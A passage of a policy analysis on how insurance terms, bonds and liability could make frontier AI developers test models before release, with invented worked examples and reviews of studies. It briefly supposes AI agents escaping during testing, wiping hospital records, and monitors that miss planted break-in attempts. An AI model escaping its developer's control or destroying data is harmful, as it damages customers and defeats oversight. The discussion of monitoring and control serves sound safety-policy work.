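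The argument is weaker if the agency sets the bond by guessing about an accident that has never happened. A small developer with a fairly harmless model might then have to cancel the release because it could not afford the research to correct the guess. The largest developers could pay and would face less competition. To limit this, the agency should base the bond on what the model can do, so a weak model needs only a small deposit whoever makes it.

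The agency could also require developers whose models pose little danger to post only the deposit against broken promises. If a small company's tests cost $3.5 million and inspectors would catch skipped tests half the time, a deposit of slightly more than $7 million would remove the gain from skipping them. At the same 21% difference, that deposit would cost the company about $1.5 million a year, but victims could collect almost nothing from it.

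## Writing terms that make a developer test, and enforcing them

If a developer puts down a deposit that it loses for breaking its testing promises, an agency must approve the list of tests, and inspectors must check whether the developer ran them. An insurer can do both through the terms of its policy. These terms work only if the developer wants or needs the insurance and the insurer is willing to enforce them against a paying customer.

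### The file for one release

Suppose the developer in the hospital example wants to release a new hosted model whose agents can work on a customer's network for days. The developer asks for the same policy as before, with a $100 million limit, a $10 million deductible and a $3 million premium. The insurer opens an underwriting file, which holds the evidence it will use to decide whether to offer coverage and on what terms.

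Underwriters already ask AI companies for evaluation results, records of bias tests, rules for human review and model cards (short descriptions of what a model can do and how its developer tested it), according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*. A frontier release would need a fuller file, such as this invented one:

| What the developer submits | What the insurer checks | Term that follows |
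|---|---|---|
| Results of every safety test, including failures | Reruns a random sample on the version customers will get | Cover starts only when that version has passed |
| Safety plan, with the findings that would stop the release | Who can stop it, and whether monitoring catches break-in attempts that the insurer plants | Monitoring stays on, and the planted attempts continue every month |
| Incident history, including near misses in testing | Whether a sample of logs matches the reported incidents | The developer reports each new incident within three days |
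| Outside audit | Who chose the auditor, what access it had and which findings remain open | The limit stays low until the developer has fixed those findings |
| Release plan for the next year | Who will use the model, with which tools, and whether the weights will be public | The policy names the models and stages it covers |

The insurer reruns tests because the developer may have changed the model since testing it, or may not have reported every failure. If 2% of runs fail, a random sample of 150 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If only 0.1% fail, the chance is about 14%. A rerun can therefore expose a developer that hides common failures, but like other tests, it is weak evidence about rare ones.

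Someone at the developer also has to sign the application. David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps policyholders recover money from insurers, told Help Net Security that a risk manager can vouch for a company's rules more easily than for whether staff follow them. He suggests having the risk manager vouch only for what they personally know. That is fair to the risk manager, but the insurer should also ask the person who ran the tests to sign.

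### When cover starts, and for which model

The strongest term is a condition precedent, something that must happen before the insurer owes anything. The policy could state that cover for the new model begins when an outside tester confirms that the release version has passed the listed tests. If the developer releases the model a day earlier, it has no cover for harm done that day. A court can apply this term by checking two dates, whereas the parties could easily dispute whether the developer had kept a promise to "test adequately". The policy has to set the pass mark from the start, and the developer has to report every attempt. Otherwise it could repeat a test until the model happened to pass.

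A policy that lists models by name needs to define what counts as the same model, because developers often change a hosted model without renaming it, for example by giving it new tools. The policy could require two weeks' notice before the developer retrains the model, connects it to new kinds of systems, weakens a safeguard or opens it to a wider group. The developer should also have to tell the insurer at once if the model exceeds an agreed score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Urgent security repairs should be exempt from the notice period, since waiting would increase the risk, but the developer should report them afterwards.

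The limit could rise as the release widens:

| Stage | Limit | What the developer must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use and testing | $50 million | Monitoring catches 95% of planted break-in attempts |
| Selected customers | $75 million | The release version has passed, and the developer has fixed open audit findings |
| General availability | $100 million | Sixty days with selected customers and no serious incident left unexplained |
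| Open weights | Separate policy | Results of tests with the safeguards removed |

The developer bears more of any loss until it has produced the evidence for the next stage. The first limit shouldn't be close to zero, because a model can do damage during testing, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The sixty-day condition applies only to incidents "left unexplained" so that a developer doesn't lose its higher limit by reporting and investigating a near miss.

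Cancellation is a weaker sanction than it looks. Liability policies for technology companies usually cover claims made during the policy period, whenever the mistake happened. If the agent wiped the hospitals' records in May, the insurer cancelled in June and the hospitals sued in July, the insurer might pay them nothing unless the policy gave the developer extra time to report claims. State laws also restrict when insurers can cancel many commercial policies partway through the year. It would usually be better for the insurer to refuse to cover a wider release while still covering harm from the model's existing use.

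### Yearly policies and models released weeks apart

When the US Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on cyber insurance in 2012, people hoped insurers would keep up with new threats because they revise their policies every year. Schwarcz and Wolff write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that cyber insurance failed to fulfil this hope. Frontier AI changes even faster. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations is "measured in weeks" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026). If a developer replaced its main model every eight weeks, the model an insurer examined in January would be current for only about 15% of the policy year.

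| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every model released during the year | No gaps | The insurer carries models it has never examined |
| Add each model after a full review | The terms fit the model | Reviews are expensive, and the developer may release before the insurer agrees |
| Cover each new model automatically for 30 days at a quarter of the limit | Some cover during the review | The insurer is exposed when it knows least |
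| Write a separate policy for each release | The price fits the model | The two sides may dispute which policy applies |
| Monitor the developer all year | The insurer can react within days | It needs access to logs and unreleased models |

The insurer can't afford a full review of every model at this premium. If the developer released six models a year and each review cost $300,000, the insurer would spend $1.8 million on reviews and an expected $2 million on claims, against a premium of $3 million. If it fully reviewed only two models and spent $50,000 on a short check of each of the others, its total spending would fall to $2.8 million, leaving only $200,000 for salaries and capital. A pool of 20 insurers that shared one review and charged for a $500 million limit could afford to spend much more on reviews.

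An insurer could combine a yearly review of the developer's procedures, a brief check of every model during 30 days of reduced cover, and full reviews only for large gains in capability. Monitoring would also help. Trout points out that cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires. But an insurer can scan for many network weaknesses from outside the company, while it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access.

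Successive models can also make it unclear which year's policy pays. Many policies treat claims arising from related errors as a single claim made on the date of the first. If six models inherited one flaw, the insurer could argue that all the resulting claims belonged to the year of the first claim and shared that year's $100 million limit. Halbreich describes a similar gap after mergers, when neither the old policy nor the new one covers a claim involving conduct both before and after the deal. The policies should state in advance which one covers an inherited flaw.

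### What AIUC-1 certifies

AIUC-1, a standard developed by the AI insurance seller AIUC, already ties safety requirements to insurance cover. It applies to AI agents, and its requirements concern data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that small companies selling AI products need insurance to win contracts from large customers, and have to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout was a consultant to it at the time, so all three had an interest in the argument.

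The standard covers products built on frontier models, not the decision to release a frontier model. A company that builds a customer service agent on Claude can have the agent certified, and a frontier developer could do the same with an agent it sells. The certificate would describe how the agent handled attacks and mistakes in its intended use, but not what the underlying model could do with different tools or whether an unreleased version might escape during testing. It can also go out of date even if the certified company changes nothing, because the agent may behave differently when the model's developer replaces the underlying model.

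AIUC-1 could still provide part of the file for an agent product. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated risk models for frontier systems do not yet exist, and say AIUC and a few other organisations are working on them.

### When a developer breaks a term

An insurer's harshest response to a false application is rescission, which treats the policy as if it had never existed. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to rescind the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication widely but used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to rescind the policy.

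Halbreich advises policyholders to negotiate wording that prevents this outcome. Under that wording, a misstatement would matter only if it was important and the person who made it knew it was false, and it would never void the whole policy. A frontier developer that insurers were eager to cover could probably get such terms. They would protect a company that made an honest mistake, but they would also reward a company for keeping its risk manager ignorant.

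Insurers may also hesitate to enforce a term if doing so would hurt victims. Several American states ran funds that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks if the owners met federal technical standards. William Foskett, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, said that states with the power to withhold money from owners who broke the rules did not necessarily use that power. Owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have left the pollution in the ground.

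If the insurer rescinded the policy in the hospital example, the hospitals would lose $100 million because the developer had lied to its insurer. The policy could instead require the insurer to pay the hospitals and then recover the money from the developer, as with a surety bond. For a smaller breach, such as reporting an incident two weeks late, the policy could raise the deductible from $10 million to $30 million. The insurer is more likely to enforce a penalty of that size than one that voids the cover.

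### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff expect terms like these to do little for safety, because similar terms did little in two decades of cyber insurance. Most cyber insurers assess clients with long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Since the answers are a poor guide to risk, insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry. Clients therefore have little financial reason to improve their security, since their premiums would stay about the same.

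Schwarcz and Wolff report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light, which makes better checks hard to introduce. Insurers also lack good evidence about which security measures work best. They cite an IBM study in which 97% of companies that had a breach of an AI model or application had no access controls for their AI systems. That figure alone doesn't make a strong case for requiring the controls, because it doesn't show how many companies without a breach also lacked them.

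The most damaging part of their case concerns the investigation after an attack. The insurer supplies lawyers to oversee it, and they sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place, because the victims could use the findings in court. Trout agrees, and adds that the lawyers sometimes prevent outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. This protects the insurer from a larger claim, but the company may never learn how to prevent the next attack.

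An AI insurer would face the same temptation after an agent escaped. The policy could require a factual report of what the agent did, separate from any legal opinion about fault, and require the developer to give it to its own safety team. The developer would worry that a court could order it to hand the report to the victims. A law could reduce that worry by keeping the report's conclusions out of lawsuits while letting victims use the underlying facts. American law already keeps the conclusions of federal air accident investigators out of lawsuits.

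Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require companies to report AI incidents and carry out audits and tests. They acknowledge that regulators, too, will struggle to decide which safeguards to require. Mandatory reports would at least give regulators and insurers better data.

### What Trout says in reply

Trout accepts much of this history but draws a different conclusion. He first replies that an insurer can require a practice without knowing how much to charge for its absence. Cyber insurers eventually agreed to demand multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. An AI insurer could refuse to cover an agent without protection against prompt injection,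 in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read.

Requiring a safeguard works best when it is known to help and is easy to check. No single safeguard like that exists for an agent that might escape from its developer, so an insurer would have to require a process, such as monitoring and outside tests. It is easier to satisfy a process requirement only on paper than a login check, so the insurer in the example plants its own break-in attempts instead of accepting a document that describes the monitoring.

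Trout's second reply is that even a crude premium, based on revenue or use, discourages deployment. Such a premium doesn't reward a careful developer, but it rises as the developer deploys its models more widely, and Trout thinks competition makes developers deploy too much. However, the increase would be too small to make any developer turn down many customers. If the premium for $2 billion of cover rose in proportion to revenue, each extra $1,000 of Anthropic's sales would add only $2 to $3 to its premium, at the rates insurers have quoted to Trout.

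Trout's claim that insurance will improve safety depends on conditions that include strict liability and a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few large developers against catastrophes. He would not let a captive insurer provide the cover. He also wants laws that force companies to disclose incidents, so that lawyers can withhold less information.

The market in late 2026 meets few of these conditions. Specialist policies pay at most about $50 million, several sellers compete for clients, and victims in the United States usually have to prove negligence. Schwarcz and Wolff's forecast therefore fits the present market better than Trout's account, which describes a market that governments and developers would have to build.

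### Evidence from fuel tanks, factories, cars and reactors

The best study of the question concerns underground fuel tanks, mostly at petrol stations. In the late 1980s the US government began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund that let owners meet this requirement for a small fee, however old or leaky their tanks were. Such funds typically charged $100 per tank a year. Michigan's fund ran out of money and closed to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. The other two states kept their funds.

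*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after the change, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1990–1994 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal standards forced owners to close or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Across about 26,000 sites, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At $125,000 per cleanup, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs.

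The estimate depends on what would have happened in Michigan without the change. Michigan started with a higher rate than Illinois, so it had further to fall. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.51 leaks per 100 sites, and private insurance would have prevented about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200, which is still a large effect.

Premiums explain much of it. One insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one, but over 30 years it saved its owner premiums with a present value of more than $5,300. Another insurer refused to cover the oldest type of bare steel tank. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners with private insurance hid leaks to keep their premiums down. Failing to report a leak carried a penalty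 of $11,000 a day, inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, and an insurer could rescind the cover of an owner who had concealed a leak.

The study compares private insurance with a public fund that charged everyone the same, not insured owners with uninsured ones. It is therefore good evidence for charging by risk, but not for the claim that insurance makes companies safer than liability alone. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) comes closer to supporting that claim. It finds that insurance can lead to an efficient level of care even where small firms escape fines through bankruptcy. In both cases, insurers had advantages that AI insurers lack: anyone can check a tank's age and material, and engineers know why steel tanks leak.

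Studies of pollution insurance in China are less encouraging, and they conflict. Trout cites one by Chen and colleagues (2022) as evidence that insurance for frequent, minor pollution can make companies less careful, and one by Shi and colleagues (2023) as evidence of at best a weak improvement. He contrasts them with studies of oil spills and leaking tanks, where insurance seems to have reduced harm, and infers that insurance works better for catastrophes. The contrast fits his theory, but the studies also differ in country, law and type of insurer. A $125,000 fuel leak is also far smaller than the catastrophes that worry AI insurers.

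Some evidence from car insurance supports monitoring. Trout reports an American study in which drivers could let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who did became 30% safer still. A frontier developer that volunteered for monitoring might likewise be one of the more careful ones, so an insurer that made monitoring optional would learn least about its riskiest clients.

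Nuclear power is the closest of these examples to frontier AI, but the evidence is harder to interpret. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that inspects plants and charges by risk, employs nuclear engineers. It was already insuring operators when Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. After the accident, the operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. The industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections when it sets premiums. According to Trout, the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

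Critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. They may deserve some of it, but the operators had also just seen what an accident could do to their industry, and their regulator could revoke a licence. No group of similar plants went without the insurers' inspections, so nobody can say how much the inspections contributed to the decline.

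### Directors who lose their personal cover

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. It has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding", and it says only that companies "should" adopt its controls (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). One control is an independent board committee that receives reports from internal and outside auditors and has to ensure that the company fixes any problems they find, according to the text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026).

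David Sacks suggested that insurers could help enforce this accord by denying directors cover over a reported safety problem, Hindustan Times reports. Suppose an auditor tells the committee in March that the developer's monitoring misses 30% of break-in attempts. In June the directors renew their insurance and state on the application that they know of nothing likely to lead to a claim. In September an agent wipes the hospitals' records, the share price falls and shareholders sue the directors. The insurer finds the March report and refuses to pay for the directors who had read it.

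In this example the directors lose their cover because of a false statement, not because they broke the accord. To enforce the accord itself, an insurer would have to write the accord's controls into the policy or the application. The accord mainly helps the insurer prove its case, by creating a record of who knew about a problem and when. Directors' lawyers would try to include the kind of wording Halbreich recommends, so that a director who never saw the report stayed covered.

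An insurer's threat to refuse cover could still matter to directors of a very rich company. A company can usually pay its directors' legal costs and damages. But Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, does not let it reimburse them for a judgment or settlement in a suit that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Insurance can pay in those cases. Since 2022 Delaware has also let companies provide this insurance through a captive insurer, with exceptions for fraud and similar conduct. A developer with enough money could therefore replace much of the cover that an outside insurer refused.

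The threat of losing cover for having read a clear warning could also make directors prefer a vague warning, or none, which is the same problem that lawyers create after a cyberattack. The insurer could avoid this by basing the exclusion on how directors respond to the warning. The policy would cover directors who disclosed the March finding and held back the release until the developer had fixed the problem, and exclude those who approved the release without a fix.

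## Calculating the effect on the release date

An insurer's testing terms delay a release only if the developer would rather wait than release without cover. That depends on how much of a disaster's cost the developer would have to pay, and on how much each week of waiting costs it. The calculation below combines the two. Its figures are invented, so it shows which arrangements could change a release date, but not how long any real developer would wait.

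### One developer without rivals

A developer has finished a model and has to decide how long to test it. If it released the model immediately, the chance of a disaster would be 1%. Testing lets the developer find and fix some of the dangers, so after t weeks of testing the chance is 1% × e^(−0.1t), which halves about every seven weeks. A disaster would do $100 billion of harm. Each week of delay costs the developer $30 million, which for now is also what society loses by not having the model.

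If the developer would bear X of the harm, the cost it expects is:

Cost = 1% × e^(−0.1t) × X + $30 million × t

It pays to keep testing as long as another week reduces the first part by more than $30 million. The cheapest release date for the developer is therefore:

t = 10 × ln(X ÷ $30 billion)

If X is below $30 billion, even the first week of testing costs more than it saves, and the developer releases the model immediately.

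A developer that bears the whole $100 billion waits about 12 weeks. The first week removes $95 million of expected harm, while the thirteenth would remove only $29 million. Waiting 12 weeks costs about $360 million and reduces expected harm from $1 billion to $300 million. Because this developer bears all the harm and the full cost of delay, its choice is also the best one for society.

A developer that bears $20 billion of the harm doesn't wait at all, because the first week of testing would save it $19 million and cost it $30 million. It might bear that amount because it owns only $20 billion, or because it is rich but expects courts to hold it liable for one such disaster in five. A developer with full cover at a flat price bears none of the harm, so testing saves it nothing.

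| Arrangement | Weeks of testing | Chance of disaster at release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bears all $100 billion | 12 | 0.3% |
| Developer bears $20 billion | 0 | 1% |
| Full cover at a flat price | 0 | 1% |
| Developer bears $20 billion and buys a $2 billion policy priced on testing | 0 | 1% |
| No release without cover, and the insurer refuses cover until the chance has halved | 7 | 0.5% |

### Why a refusal can do more than a price

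The $2 billion policy in the table has a premium of five times the expected loss. Without testing, the expected loss is $20 million and the premium is $100 million, slightly less than insurers' quoted rates would imply. The policy adds to what victims can collect but leaves the developer's own $20 billion at risk. A week of testing lowers the premium by about $9.5 million and the developer's own expected loss by $19 million. The total reduction of about $28.5 million is less than the $30 million the week costs.

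The same policy would delay release by less than a week for a developer that bears all the losses itself, from 12.0 weeks of testing to 12.8. If the premium only equalled the expected loss, the release date wouldn't change, because longer testing would reduce the premium by exactly as much as it would have reduced the developer's own expected losses without insurance.

A risk-based premium rewards testing in proportion to the policy's limit, and the $2 billion limit is small next to $100 billion of harm. But if an insurer refuses to cover a developer that can't release without insurance, the developer stands to lose all the income from the model, whatever the limit is. In the example, the developer waits seven weeks, which costs $208 million and reduces expected harm by $500 million. Society gets about 86% of the gain from the ideal 12-week wait.

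If the developer is allowed to release without insurance, the refusal may not delay the release. Waiting seven weeks costs the $20 billion developer $208 million and reduces its own expected loss by $100 million, leaving it $108 million worse off. It will wait only if releasing uninsured would cost it more than that, for example because large customers demand proof of insurance. A developer that can pay its own claims and whose customers don't ask for proof would release without waiting.

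Withholding insurance has worked in oil shipping. Almost every major oil port requires tankers to carry liability insurance, according to CSIS. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. The European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil that year, so the loss of insurance doesn't explain the whole fall. But a cheaper policy or greater wealth didn't help an owner whose tanker couldn't unload. No customer or regulator has comparable control over the release of AI models.

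An insurer can also refuse coverage for too long, since it doesn't bear the cost of delay. If it insisted on an accident risk of 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to test for 46 weeks. That would cost about $1.4 billion but prevent only $990 million of expected harm. Since tests provide little evidence about accidents this rare, the insurer would in practice have to name tests the model must pass, and the delay would depend on how hard those tests were.

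### If testing works faster or slower

The 12-week result depends on how quickly testing reduces the chance of harm. If the chance fell only as e^(−0.02t), a week of testing would remove at most $20 million of expected harm, and even a developer that bore all of the harm would release immediately. If testing worked twice as fast as in the main example, the same developer would wait 9.5 weeks and release with a 0.15% chance of harm. The developer that bears $20 billion would then also test, for less than a week and a half.

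Nobody has measured how quickly safety research makes frontier models less dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when a regulator has to set rules without knowing this speed. In the paper's scenario, safety research has to make the most advanced model about 57 times less dangerous to satisfy a monthly limit on risk. At the assumed productivity, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17.2 months. At half that productivity, it would need more than 34 months, longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for development. An insurer that refuses cover until a model reaches a fixed level of safety would also be setting a condition without knowing whether it would delay release by weeks or years.

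The formula also leaves out the possibility that testing reveals a model to be much more dangerous than expected. Suppose nine models in ten are harmless and the tenth has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the average chance is still 1%. Four weeks of tests, costing $120 million, would show which kind the developer has. A safe release would earn $500 million. If the developer would bear $20 billion of the cost of a disaster and releases without testing, it expects to make $500 million minus $200 million, or $300 million. If it tests first and cancels the release of a dangerous model, it expects to make $450 million minus $120 million, or $330 million. It therefore delays the release to test, although the main formula gives no delay when the developer bears $20 billion.

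Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) and Joshua Gans (2025) examine how quickly to adopt a technology while society learns about its harms, as Gan notes in his review of the subject. He also cites a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that a speed limit which adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee. An insurance policy whose coverage limit rises as the developer produces evidence is similar in form, although an insurer would adjust the limit to protect its own money.

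### Developers that can't pay for the harm

The judgment-proof problem, on which the economist Steven Shavell is a leading writer, explains why the developer with $200 million in assets skipped its tests in the hospital example. Such a company also has no reason to buy insurance against harm it could never pay for. In this argument, insurance can restore the incentive to take care only if it is compulsory and the premium depends on how careful the company is.

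In the model, a developer with no assets would test for the full 12 weeks if it had to buy $100 billion of cover at a fair, risk-based price. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. With a fairly priced policy of that size, the developer would release immediately. If the premium were five times the expected loss, it would rise to $1 billion for an AI model released without tests, and the developer would again wait 12 weeks. The price of insurance can therefore change the release date when both the limit and the mark-up are large. However, a developer with no assets could hardly pay that premium, and the $20 billion limit is 40 times the amount Trout expects insurers to offer.

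Trout cites the economist Randolph Beard's point that care is slightly cheaper for a company that may go bankrupt, because it would lose that money in a disaster anyway. Shavell replied that this matters less the rarer the disaster is. In the model, a $30 million week of testing would effectively cost such a developer $29.7 million, which changes almost nothing. Trout also notes that theorists disagree on the best remedy. Requiring a company to hold minimum assets may work better when care mainly makes accidents less likely, and insurance may work better when care mainly makes them less severe. Testing before release mostly makes accidents less likely, which is an argument for a deposit like the assurance bond.

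The threat of bankruptcy can deter a company more than the basic argument suggests, because its owners would also lose future profits. In the model, a developer with $20 billion in assets and future profits worth $50 billion has $70 billion to lose and tests for eight and a half weeks. Trout reports that Evans and Gilpatric found companies may even take too much care when lawsuits are the main threat to their survival. When poor profits are the main threat, companies take less care than the judgment-proof argument alone predicts. This is probably the case for a start-up that has to show fast growth before its next funding round.

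#### Why Trout changed his mind

In 2024 Trout cited the judgment-proof problem as a principal reason to make AI insurance compulsory. He later examined the main developers' finances and concluded that other problems mattered as much or more. He asked whether each developer could pay an unexpected $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Several start-ups probably couldn't, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

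His figures date from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. By September 2026 it held more than twice that in cash and short-term investments, so his conclusion now fits Anthropic much better than it did then. For a developer this rich, how much money it has may matter less than whether victims could prove their case.

Trout also thinks that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is an intuition rather than evidence, but it is consistent with the model's result when a developer has rivals.

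### When rivals can take the sales

Suppose a rival is ready to sell a similar model, and each week of delay now costs the developer $120 million. Of this, $30 million is value that nobody gets and $90 million is profit that goes to the rival. The level of liability at which testing becomes worthwhile rises from $30 billion to $120 billion, so even a developer that would pay for the whole $100 billion disaster releases its model immediately.

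A leading developer could afford the $120 million. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026, so $120 million is about 9% of one week's revenue.

The rival gains the $90 million, so society doesn't lose it, and the best wait for society is still about 12 weeks. For liability alone to make the developer wait that long, a court would have to charge it $400 billion, four times the harm. But some of the $90 million could be a loss to society if the rival's model is worse or costs more to run. The rival's model could also cause a disaster, in which case the first developer's caution would protect the public less than calculated here.

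Making both developers fully liable doesn't solve this. The table shows the first developer's expected result if each would pay for any disaster its own model caused.

| | Rival tests for 12 weeks | Rival releases immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for 12 weeks | Loses $661 million | Loses $1,741 million |
| Developer releases immediately | Gains $80 million | Loses $1,000 million |

The developer does better by releasing immediately, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release immediately and each expects to lose $1 billion, compared with $661 million if both had tested.

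A term that requires both developers to test for 12 weeks would help them both. Neither could take the other's sales by cutting its tests short, so the cost of waiting would fall back to $30 million a week. The term should set a minimum testing period rather than a common release date, so that a developer that finishes its model six weeks early keeps its lead. A common date would remove that lead and give the developer less reason to cooperate.

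An insurer that imposes the term on only one of them can't achieve this. A seven-week refusal would then cost the $20 billion developer about $830 million, or $730 million after subtracting the reduction in its own expected losses, so it would have a strong reason to find a more lenient insurer or go without insurance. One insurer covering all the leading developers could hold them to the same tests. Trout adds that such an insurer wouldn't care which of its clients won the race. But developers that insure themselves, or that work in countries where the insurer has no clients, could still release early.

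Those with a long lead also lose less by waiting. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's progress stopped. If that is right, the leading country could require 12 weeks of tests without losing its lead. Developers in the same country often have much smaller leads over one another, so a common rule matters most among them.

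### A larger model of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three competing laboratories in more detail. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Each laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. A laboratory that arrives first is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

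| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule, and the others respond | Not given | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

When one laboratory slows down, the others cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 35%. Even so, one laboratory acting alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. If the prize were smaller, its rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

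Gan measures the pressure to race by how much an extra month must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts the delay. Racing laboratories require a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points in cumulative hazard, his measure of danger added up over time. Under a rule common to all laboratories, 0.25 points is enough. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points, and another 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

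Full liability resembles a change that Gan tests, in which each laboratory counts all of that danger but still competes for the prize. This change lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. The effect is much larger than in the simple model above, where full liability causes no delay at $120 million a week. The comparison is loose because Gan counts losses to the laboratories, not harm to the public. It still suggests that liability could slow a race considerably without ending it, and that the simple model's result of no delay depends on the numbers chosen.

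Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project rather than measuring it. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so the result can't show that real developers race because of the prize. If the starting chance is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, and the contest explains less of the difference. In both versions, a rule that binds every laboratory works much better than restraint by one.

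Gan's model contains no insurers, but one of its results is relevant to the terms insurers set. If every laboratory has to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing laboratories respond to the lower danger by going faster. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also controls their speed. An insurer that demands more safety work but leaves the timetable to the developer could lose part of the benefit in the same way. Gan also expects the White House accord not to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

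### Optimism and a shared reputation

A developer can also release too early because it underestimates the danger. Suppose it would bear the full $100 billion but believes the chance of disaster is 0.2% when it is 1%. It releases immediately, just like a developer that expects to pay only a fifth of the harm, but raising its liability wouldn't correct its belief.

Trout argues that young companies tend to neglect rare disasters, and that the company most willing to race is probably the one that most underestimates them. An insurer with a more realistic estimate would charge for the risk up front, so the developer would face a definite cost instead of an accident it doesn't expect. The premium on a $2 billion policy is too small to change the release date, as calculated earlier. If the insurer refused coverage based on its own estimate, the date could change. But a refusal helps only if the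 insurer is better informed than the developer, and insurers know less about a new model than its developer does.

The problem remains even if every developer means well. Trout cites the "unilateralist's curse", in which one mistaken actor is enough to cause harm that the others avoided. If five developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it.

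Competition encourages some safety work. Trout expects developers to spend heavily on making their models invent facts less often, because customers notice these errors and the company that solved the problem would win business. Developers have no such incentive to prevent rare disasters that mostly hurt outsiders. As evidence of neglect, he cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The reports of rushed tests are the most relevant to release dates. The survey covered research priorities in general, so it is weak evidence about when models are released.

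A disaster at one developer could also damage the whole industry, as the accident at Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power. Suppose it would cost developers a combined $40 billion in lost business. A developer with a fifth of the market would lose $8 billion of this. With $20 billion in liability, its total loss would be $28 billion, which in the model is still too little to make it test. If it had to bear the whole $40 billion, its total loss would be $60 billion and it would test for seven weeks. A mutual could bring it closer to that by charging a developer more when its releases endanger the others.

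A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to come out. According to Trout, other nuclear operators pressed the two companies to settle out of court. He presents this as an example of an industry beginning to police itself, but it protected the industry's image by keeping information from the public. A mutual of AI developers would face the same temptation if tests before a release revealed a flaw that its members shared.

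### How cover could bring a release forward

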